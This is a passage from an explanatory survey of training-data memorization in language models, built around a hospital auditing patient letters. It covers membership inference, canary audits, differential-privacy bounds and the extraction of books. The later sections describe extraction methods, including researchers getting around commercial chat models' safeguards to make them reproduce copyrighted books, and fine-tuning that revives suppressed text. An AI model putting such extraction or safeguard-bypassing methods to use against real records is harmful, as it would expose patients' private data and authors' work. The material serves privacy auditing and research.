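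Random selection can provide a sound comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) points out that a claimant must show how often the test would wrongly flag a developer that never trained on the text, and that this rate is usually unknown. The claimant can establish the rate by picking the text at random from a list before publishing it. Suppose the list has 1,000 entries. If the developer never trained on the published entry, that entry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, even if some entries are easier to predict than others. Canaries can meet this condition, and the coin flips in the OLMo experiment do, but letters that a hospital wrote years ago do not.

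### Repetition, forgetting and later training

The effect of training on an arXiv paper grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. Each figure for repeated papers comes from about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers determine the threshold. Even at eight copies, only about 44% of positive results would be correct if 1% of the candidates had been in the training data.

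Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted papers at 24 checkpoints during mid-training and found substantial forgetting, even though early and late papers were about equally detectable at the end. Papers inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.084, of which 21% survived to the end. Papers inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022, because the learning rate was much lower by then, but kept 82% of that effect. Both groups therefore ended with an effect of about 0.018. A schedule that lowered the learning rate differently would not produce this balance.

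Turning the model into a chat assistant did not remove the trace. The researchers put both models through AI2's official post-training: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. At the stage that corresponds to AI2's released assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts. Which documents showed the effect also changed, since a pair's effect before post-training had a correlation of only 0.32 with its effect afterward. Evidence about a collection thus survives post-training better than evidence about a particular document.

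### An attack with many reference models

More reference models might seem the obvious way to improve a decision about one document. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, works like this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it and argued that researchers should judge attacks by their true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. To test a document x, the attacker trains many models on random subsets of similar data, some with x and some without. The attacker records how well each model predicts x and fits one distribution to each group. If s is the target model's own score on x, the result is:

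Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

A high ratio means that the target behaves more like the models that trained on x.

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When they trained each model once on an amount of text suited to its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553. Repetition again raised the AUC substantially, from 0.573 to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes over the data.

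With a single reference model, the OLMo experiment got a higher AUC (0.767) than LiRA did on any of the models trained in one pass, but the two results are only loosely comparable. OLMo's reference is a twin that differs from the tested model only in the inserted text, whereas each LiRA reference trains on a random half of the data pool. OLMo's documents also appeared in the last stage before post-training and started at the beginning of a training window, which may have made them easier to detect.

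Hayes and colleagues also found that a membership inference attack can identify a training document by luck. They trained 127 models on the same data in different orders and attacked each one. The AUC stayed close to 0.752. But at a 2% false-positive rate, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of the training documents were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with each of these documents flagged in about half the models. For such a document, a positive result depends on the order of the training data. They also found no correlation between this attack's success and standard extraction, so text that the membership test misses may still be extractable from the model.

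### How far the OLMo result carries

Models larger than 1 billion parameters probably retain more. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on data with randomly inserted passages, biographies and test questions. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized text after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter models. But training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened memorization of the same insertions, and commercial models train on much more than 500 billion.

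Inserting documents during mid-training also makes a trace easier to find. In *Hubble*'s smaller models, text inserted only during the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable memorization by the end, while text inserted only during the last quarter left more than text spread over the whole run. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat OLMo's pretraining, so their figures don't apply to a document that appeared once, trillions of tokens before the end of training.

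Unlike most auditors, the hospital can train a close reference model itself, but it would still need letters from similar patients that it kept out of both models. The detection rates would probably differ from OLMo's, because fine-tuning often repeats a small collection several times and a patient's diagnosis may recur in a dozen letters.

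## Planting secrets in fine-tuning data

The hospital lacks comparable letters, but it can invent some about patients who don't exist. It plants a random half of them in the training data and keeps the other half out. Researchers call such planted records canaries. Because the split is random, a systematic difference in the model's behavior on the two halves must come from training.

### How a canary audit works

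1. Write the records. Each has a context, such as a name and date of birth, and a secret that nobody could guess from the context, such as a four-digit code.
2. Choose half of the records at random and add them to the training data, once or several times each.
3. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. Score every record, planted or held out, for instance by the probability that the model gives the secret after its context.
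5. Set a threshold that only 1% of the held-out records exceed, and count the planted records above it.

The auditor can also prompt the model with the context and check whether it produces the secret. Training can leave a clear trace of a secret without getting that far, and a score called exposure measures such traces. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, rank all possible secrets by the probability that the model gives them and compute:

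exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. The true code has an exposure of 13.29 if the model ranks it first and 6.64 if the model ranks it 100th. A code that never occurred in training has an even chance of ranking in the lower half, where exposure is below 1, so a median exposure of about 1 is not evidence of memorization. The model may not produce even a code it ranks first, because a continuation that isn't a code may be more probable.

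If the hospital trained with differential privacy, the same records can test the guarantee. If δ is zero and a coin flip decided whether to plant each record, the probability that an attack correctly guesses whether a record was planted is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. An attack that does better shows that the true ε is larger than claimed.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) compute a lower bound on the privacy loss, ε, with a method by Steinke and colleagues that needs only one training run. They generate 1,000 canaries, plant 500, and make 100 guesses about which ones they planted. The bound is the smallest ε that would give at least a 1% chance of as many correct guesses as they made. It is zero for 62 correct guesses, 1 for about 84, and 2.99 for all 100.

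Therefore, even a perfect attack could not show that a model trained at ε = 4 leaks as much as the guarantee allows. The audit is more useful for catching mistakes. If the hospital's software reports ε = 0.5 and the audit finds that ε is at least 1, there is almost certainly an error in the code or the privacy accounting.

### Choosing the canaries

Developers have often used random tokens as secrets and concluded that their models memorize little. Panda and colleagues tested other designs by fine-tuning ten small models on conversations and restaurant descriptions, usually with a one-token secret at the end of an ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they detected 4.2% of the random-token secrets at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 49.6% of the secrets with the improved design. A hospital that tested only with random tokens would have approved a training procedure that leaks badly.

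The most reliable design used tokens that occur nowhere else in the training data. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and training on a new token changes a row that was previously unused. Developers can add such tokens for the audit and remove them afterwards. Another design used the rarest ordinary tokens, and a third used pairs of tokens that seldom follow each other.

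The choice of canary matters just as much for differential privacy. For GPT-2 models trained at ε = 4, new-token canaries gave lower bounds on ε that averaged 0.77 at 99% confidence, while random canaries gave zero. Each canary appeared about 100 times in training. With about one exposure, even new-token canaries gave a bound of zero.

Real data, such as a patient's letter, doesn't contain tokens invented for an audit. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for canaries closer to real data. They prompted the chat version of a model to write office emails from an energy company around the year 2000, and sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more frequent. The results read like ordinary emails at a temperature of 0.8, but at 2 they begin sensibly and then break down into fragments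 in several languages.

They planted 3,000 of these emails in the Enron corpus, a collection of real company emails, and held out another 3,000. After fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, they found membership easiest to detect for canaries generated at high temperatures. Getting the model to complete the last 10 tokens of a planted text worked best at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5. Strings of purely random tokens were weak canaries unless each occurred 30 times.

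A small LoRA add-on may lack the capacity to store such strings. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the best temperature rose from 0.8–1 for the smallest add-on to 2 for the largest, and the fully fine-tuned model memorized even random tokens. The most unusual record is therefore not always the easiest to memorize, so the hospital should plant several kinds.

Generated canaries are also practical because nobody needs to look at private data to write them, and auditors can read them freely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting them in the training data of the model the hospital will use, so that the audit covers that model rather than a similar one. However, with ten copies each, their canaries took up 6.4% of the training data, far more than a hospital would want, and many copies of the high-temperature canaries made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

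### How many copies make a secret extractable

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a secret must appear in training data before someone can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with its preceding text, between 1 and 50 times among 75,000 other training examples, and left another 1,000 out of the data. They then trained LoRA adapters for four models in three passes over the data, so each model trained on even a single copy three times.

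The attacker in this experiment knows the text before the secret and asks the model for the missing value. The table shows how many secrets appeared in the model's answers, averaged over three training runs. The model always chose the most probable next token.

| Copies in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
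| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |
| First level with at least half extracted | 10 | 10 | 50 | Not reached |

Each repetition level used different secrets, so the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every level. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten, which confirms that repetition was responsible. A hospital's records could easily repeat a fact ten times, since the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' archive had 14 notes on average and a chronic diagnosis may recur in most of them.

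VaultGemma looks the safest in this table, but its privacy guarantee covers only pretraining, and it leaked far more in a second set of runs. For those runs, Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings based on how well it performed its tasks. With ten copies of each secret, VaultGemma produced 95.8% of the secrets and Gemma 3 produced 93.6%. Gemma 3 also produced about 30% of the secrets planted only once, though this figure varied widely between runs. The thresholds in the table apply to only one training recipe, so a hospital cannot use them to choose a safe model.

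The timing of the copies also affects exposure. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers and planted four-digit codes eight times each. When the learning rate stayed constant, median exposure was 3.68 for codes in the first fifth of training, 8.74 in the middle and 13.29, the maximum possible, in the last fifth. When the learning rate declined during training, the order reversed, and median exposure was 8.76 for the early codes and 1.32 for the late ones. The hospital should therefore spread its canaries over the training run in the same way as the letters they stand for.

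More surprisingly, a canary's exposure also depends on what else the auditor plants. Codes with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run had four copies. When the run also contained canaries with more copies, the median for the four-copy codes reached the maximum. The researchers saw the same pattern in models that process images, but they do not establish its cause. Noor and colleagues' main runs also mixed all six levels, so some of their secrets with few copies might have leaked less in runs without the more heavily copied ones.

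### Detecting a secret and extracting it

Noor and colleagues tested whether membership scores could help a hospital pick out the letters most at risk. Looking only at planted secrets, they checked whether the scores were higher for those they could extract. Across all models without added noise, exposure and the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, each had an AUC of 0.69. A recent attack that compares predictions over short windows of text had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Yet in the separately tuned runs, the same attack distinguished planted from held-out records with an AUC above 0.96 for three of the four models.

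The two tests measure different things. For example, training might raise the probability of a phone number from one in a billion to one in a thousand. That would be overwhelming evidence that the number was in the data, but a user who asks for it would still almost always get something else.

Ranking the secrets by number of copies would have worked better than any of these scores. For Llama 3.2 1B, the extraction rates imply an AUC of about 0.96 for this ranking, compared with 0.70 for exposure. Copies are easy to count in this experiment because each secret is an exact string, but in real letters the same diagnosis may appear under several names.

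### What clipping and noise achieve

DP-SGD combines clipping with noise, and Noor and colleagues separated the two by training some models with clipping alone. With ten copies of each secret, clipping cut Llama's extraction rate from 64.4% to 2.2%. The number of copies at which they could extract at least half the secrets rose from 10 to 50 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2, but both models still produced every secret at 50 copies. Clipping made no real difference to VaultGemma at 50 copies, and for Gemma 3 it raised extraction from 61.7% to 83.3%.

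When the researchers also added noise, at ε = 5, they extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts covering every secret, model and training run. Ten random samples per secret produced none either. They got the same result at ε = 3 and ε = 8, where they tested secrets with 1, 10 and 50 copies.

The formal guarantee is too weak to explain this success. It is weak at ε = 5 even for a single example, and for a secret with 50 copies it loosens to ε = 250, which guarantees no meaningful protection. Noise evidently protects against these attacks far better than can be proven, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

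Mitchell and colleagues found something similar when they added too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. After equally long training, models with this noise leaked clearly less than models with clipping alone. The researchers regard leakage as worrying when an attack performs about as well as one that catches 75% of planted records at a 25% false-positive rate. Only some of the generated canaries still leaked that much, so an auditor using any of the older canary types would have had no reason to object to this noise level.

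The privacy measures also lowered accuracy. One task in Noor and colleagues' experiment was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% without privacy measures to 47% at ε = 5, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing would achieve. Learning so little from the training data would be expected to reduce leakage, but it cannot fully explain the protection, because in the separately tuned runs Gemma 2 produced no secrets while keeping an accuracy of 79%, compared with 87% without noise.

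### Secrets in the prompt

A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and a reply, and the model learns to predict only the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it matters a great deal whether a secret in the reply also appears in the prompt. In one version of their bank experiment, the prompt and the reply both contained the customer's four-digit code. In the other, "[redacted]" replaced the code in the prompt. They then tested both models with prompts that left the code out.

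With redacted prompts, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies. With the code visible, it was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 copies. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the model trained with the code visible copied it every time. That model could predict the reply by copying, so storing the code would have done little to improve its predictions during training. Disguising the code in the prompt, for instance as fruit names that the model had to decipher, generally gave results between the two extremes.

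If the hospital's training prompts contain the doctor's notes and the letters repeat the diagnosis from them, the model may mostly learn to copy. A diagnosis that appears only in the letter is more dangerous, because the model can predict it only by memorizing it. The same was true of Noor and colleagues' phone numbers. When the hospital tests for memorization, it also has to remove the secret from the prompt, or it will mistake copying for recall. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend running the test three ways, with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another secret.

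Personal data may also appear only in the prompt. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep and colleagues studied this case with 26,306 discharge summaries from the orthopedics department of a Munich university hospital. They fine-tuned models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the document. They then prompted the models with the 50 tokens that came before a person's name in a training document and checked whether the right name followed.

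Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name once before fine-tuning and about once on average afterwards. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the untuned model was right 25 times, with 15 different names. After fine-tuning, it was right 46 times on average over five runs, but with 14 different names. Fine-tuning made the model repeat a few names more often without exposing more people. The larger Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer correct answers after fine-tuning, dropping from 83 to 48.

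These comparisons with the untuned model are essential because many German names are easy to guess. The researchers also prompted the fine-tuned model to recover text from its training, and counted the different names from the archive that appeared in the output. The count rose from 1,334 to 17,725. The untuned model, which had never trained on the summaries, produced 17,282 names with the same prompt, so nearly all of the increase must have a cause other than memorization of the summaries. The researchers still conclude from the increase that plain prompts underestimate memorization.

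The same problem affects their finding that repetition poorly predicts leakage. The number of times a name occurred in the archive explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. This seems to contradict Noor and colleagues, but the count includes names the model could guess, and training never required it to predict any of them. Some of the most frequent names appeared in document headers, which had no bearing on the follow-up plan. The model memorized those names only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

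Differential privacy at ε = 6 reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's average number of correct names from 46 to 27, about the level of the untuned model, but had no effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. Further training that rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for masking names left only 3 correct answers. This is far fewer than the untuned model's 83, which suggests that the model had learned to withhold names in general. It does not establish that any memorized name was removed from the weights.

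### Auditing synthetic data

The hospital could keep its fine-tuned model private and share only invented letters that the model generates. Mitchell and colleagues developed an audit for this situation:

1. Fine-tune a model on the private data with canaries planted in it.
2. Generate the synthetic data, in their case 100,000 emails.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the synthetic emails alone.
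4. Score the planted and held-out canaries with this second model.

Earlier audits searched the synthetic texts for passages or pairs of words that resembled a canary, or planted record. A canary may instead slightly shift word choice and topics throughout the collection, without a recognizable copy anywhere. Training on the whole collection adds these shifts together.

With ten copies of each canary, the new audit detected up to 32.7% of the planted records at a 1% false-positive rate, while a simple model built from pairs of adjacent tokens detected 1.5%. The second language model could complete some of the planted texts, so synthetic data can preserve private wording. With three copies, however, the best detection rate was only 2.8%. Attacks on the fine-tuned model itself were much stronger, so releasing only the synthetic emails offered some protection. The researchers always generated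 the same number of emails, so they did not test how much more a larger release would reveal.

### From invented patients to real ones

An auditor wants to know which real records resemble the canaries that leaked. Rarity is an obvious thing to check, but a distinctive appearance can matter more. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues fine-tuned medical image models with and without particular canary images and compared how well the two versions predicted those images. The rarest class was not the most memorized. Changing images to grayscale raised memorization in one class and lowered it in another that was about as rare. On a dataset with equally common classes, the same change raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480.

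In the same study, training a LoRA add-on with differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced leakage from the most memorized class by 90%, and the models remained usable for narrow diagnostic tasks. The researchers attribute the protection to the noise, not the add-on's small size. These are image models, so the results are only weak evidence about letters. A patient with a common illness and an oddly worded letter may be more exposed than one with a rare illness and a standard letter.

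Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, bypass canaries and try to identify the vulnerable records themselves. They fine-tuned a model once on a million passages and recorded which ones it then reproduced word for word, 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt, although the original model had not. They trained a classifier to predict this from properties that need no fine-tuning:

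- how far ordinary compression software can shrink the passage
- how well the original model predicts it, and how evenly over its tokens
- how strongly a single training step on the passage would improve that prediction

For Pythia 1.4B, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.90 on chatbot conversations to 0.999 on books. In a fresh sample of a million web passages, the 1% with the highest predicted risk included about 95% of the passages the model later memorized. In the chatbot conversations, where memorization was much more common, the top 1% included only 7% of the memorized passages. Borkar and colleagues also report that removing the riskiest passages before fine-tuning substantially reduced memorization while hardly affecting the model's performance.

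A hospital could use such a classifier to decide which letters to inspect or leave out. But the classifier learns to recognize passages that the fine-tuned model will recite at length, many of which the original model could already predict fairly well. It had the most trouble identifying passages that the model predicted poorly at first and learned slowly. An unexpected diagnosis in an otherwise routine letter may well be learned this way, and the test for verbatim copying would miss it if the model worded the rest of the passage differently. The risk also rises with model size. Across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the share of memorized passages by about 2.5 to 7, depending on the dataset.

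A canary audit therefore gives the hospital a leakage rate for its invented patients under the attacks it tried. A high rate is reason enough to change the training before anyone uses the model, even though the audit cannot identify the real patients at risk. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it carries over to real patients only if their details are no easier to memorize than the planted ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues list which canaries best represent natural records as an open question. The hospital can make its invented patients more like real ones by giving them as many letters and placing their diagnoses in the same parts of the training examples. It would still have to test the real letters to find out whether the model reproduces them.

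## Getting models to reproduce their training text

The most direct way to test whether a model has retained a training document is to give it the first part and check whether it writes the rest. Researchers usually take 100 tokens from the document and prompt the model with the first 50 (the prefix). If the model reproduces the other 50 (the suffix) exactly, they count the passage as extracted. The standard version uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage is either extracted or not.

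A pass-or-fail extraction test can miss memorized text. Suppose a medical letter in the training data mentions "moderate asthma" and the model slightly prefers "mild". Greedy decoding picks "mild", so the test misses the letter, even though a doctor whose software samples at random might get the exact letter on one attempt in three. Probabilistic extraction instead computes the probability that the model, given the opening of a passage, would generate the rest. This takes a single run over the whole passage, with no text generation, but the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

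The generation probability p also tells the auditor how many attempts a user would need. The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts is:

P(at least one copy) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9, the probability p of generating all 50 in one attempt is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A 90% chance of at least one exact match then takes n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) attempts, or roughly 450. At 0.99 per token, three attempts are enough, while at 0.8 it takes about 160,000.

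### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers picked half at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

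They scored 100-token passages starting every 10 characters in each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The overlap helps because outsiders rarely know where a developer's software divided the text for training. A passage counted as extracted if the model gave its suffix a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted suffix.

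The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | Suffix probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
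| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage was below 2% for most books. But it was above 10% for many others, and the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since the two Llama models are about equally large but differ more than threefold in how much of Harry Potter they memorized.

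When the researchers instead tested random passages from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6%. Developers often report such averages, but a model with an average this low could still contain a complete copy of *1984*.

The test supplies 50 tokens of the real text before each suffix, so high coverage alone doesn't mean that a user could obtain the book. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and generated the rest with beam search, which keeps the several most probable continuations at each step. The model produced nearly the whole book, almost word for word.

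Two checks supported the 0.1% threshold. In the first, Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only a few widely copied quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible. The second tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these novels, every other suffix had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

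The researchers also extracted more of the books that the models had trained on when they lengthened the prefix, up to 800 tokens, but the gains leveled off and long stretches of most books never became extractable. Longer prefixes made no difference for the 2025 novel that the researchers tested.

### Books in commercial chat models

Commercial chat models are harder to test because they usually reply to a passage instead of continuing it, and their providers add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to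 get around the safeguards.

They counted only near-exact passages that contained at least 100 matching words and followed the order of the book. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
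| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row of the table reports a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1's figure is 4% because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. That figure reflects the model's safeguards and does not show what its weights contain.

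Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them, and still recovered 10% or less in most runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, including *1984* and two out-of-copyright books. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models got past the first step, which required only a loose match to the book's opening.

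Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages apply to systems from 2025. An auditor would have to repeat the test on a current model, whose training data and safeguards may differ.

The scoring rule also leaves out paraphrase, which may matter to an author. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* in different words, and these scored zero. Similarly, a hospital that searches only for long exact matches would miss a paraphrase that reveals a diagnosis.

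### How improbable a match must be

The 0.1% threshold was a cautious guess, and a shorter suffix or a more helpful prompt would need a different threshold. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace the guess with a matched comparison by having the auditor run the same procedure on training text and on comparable text that the model never saw. Anything that makes the unseen text easier to produce also raises the threshold for the training text.

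In one extreme example, the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, when asked to repeat a given text word for word, succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from later Wikipedia entries. Anyone who tested only the training passages might report extensive memorization, even though the model was only copying from the prompt.

Less obvious tests can fail in the same way. *Rethinking LLM memorization through the lens of adversarial compression* (2024) proposed automatically searching for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counting the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a slightly relaxed success criterion on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found such prompts for both a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

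To turn the comparison into a decision, they use a conformal test, which ranks the score of the passage in question among the scores of the unseen controls. With N controls, the p-value of a passage s is:

p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose the hospital kept 999 randomly chosen letters out of training as controls and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. A training letter then passes only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. If four controls score at least as high as a training letter, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the hospital can report that the model memorized it. With only 50 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no letter could pass at the 1% level.

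The guarantee holds for one letter at a time, so an auditor who tests thousands of letters should expect some false alarms. The guarantee also requires controls that resemble the tested letters in every way that affects the score.

A letter that fails the test may still be in the weights, as with any failed extraction. For instance, its score may fall just below that of an unusually predictable control. The test limits false alarms but does not estimate how many memorized letters it misses. The hospital would need known cases, such as canaries, to estimate that.

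Cooper and colleagues tried the method on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from 2021 to 2023 Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from 2024 entries it had not seen. Given a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding produced the correct next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Testing only training text would have made all of the 7.54% look like memorization.

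With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure is too high because its only match turned out to be text from the training data. Longer endings match less often but give much better evidence. The researchers also scored the passages by generation probability, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting false positives, they could show memorization for 2.64% of the training passages with 50-token endings, compared with 1.06% with 10-token endings.

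The two groups of Wikipedia passages differ in date, which is the same flaw that made WikiMIA unreliable for testing membership inference. An ending about a 2024 event may be hard to predict because the event is new to the model. If so, the rate for unseen text is too low, and predictability could account for more than 24% of the 10-token matches.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a check that needs no unseen documents. It compares the probability of a suffix s after its own prefix p with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

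ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is common everywhere, in which case the ratio is low. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorized failed this check. In a small experiment with 50 passages, the logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of removing the passage and retraining the model.

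A low ratio between a text's probability after its original prefix and its probability after other prefixes doesn't rule out memorization. A model could memorize a license notice that appears thousands of times in its training data and produce it after many different prefixes. The check is better suited to a patient's diagnosis, because "diabetes" is a probable word in many letters and the check tests whether the patient's name makes it more probable than other names do.

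### Memorized text that no one could sample

A single book needs a different comparison because there is no larger group of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1 70B was trained. For instance, they paired *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed older text that the later books quote, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for the earlier book.

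The thresholds for 50-token suffixes ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These correspond to an average probability of about 29% to 38% per token, which is roughly the highest the model could reach on any 50-token stretch of a new book by a familiar author. Passages above the threshold made up more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and almost a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). In the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded it.

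This version of the test has no known false-positive rate, because the threshold is the highest score in one control book, and another control might have a higher one. But the results don't depend on borderline passages. With each threshold raised by a factor of 100,000, coverage of the first three books was still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

By this standard, a passage can count as memorized even if users have almost no chance of seeing the model produce it. If the probability of producing it is 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of getting one exact copy. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it exceeds the threshold and a user could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000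 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if the copy may differ by up to five token edits.

The rest could still harm the hospital's patient. Someone who can read the model's token probabilities could rank the possible diagnoses without sampling the whole letter, as the exposure score ranks possible codes for a canary.

### Whether fine-tuning revives suppressed text

Chat training can teach a model to stop reciting books without removing them from its weights. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had been trained on earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect for books, and its measurements set off a dispute.

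Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They divided books into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text.
3. They gave the fine-tuned models summaries of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt.
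4. They marked every word of the book that belonged to a run of at least five words found in any of the outputs, leaving out runs that also appeared in the prompt. Coverage is the share of words marked.

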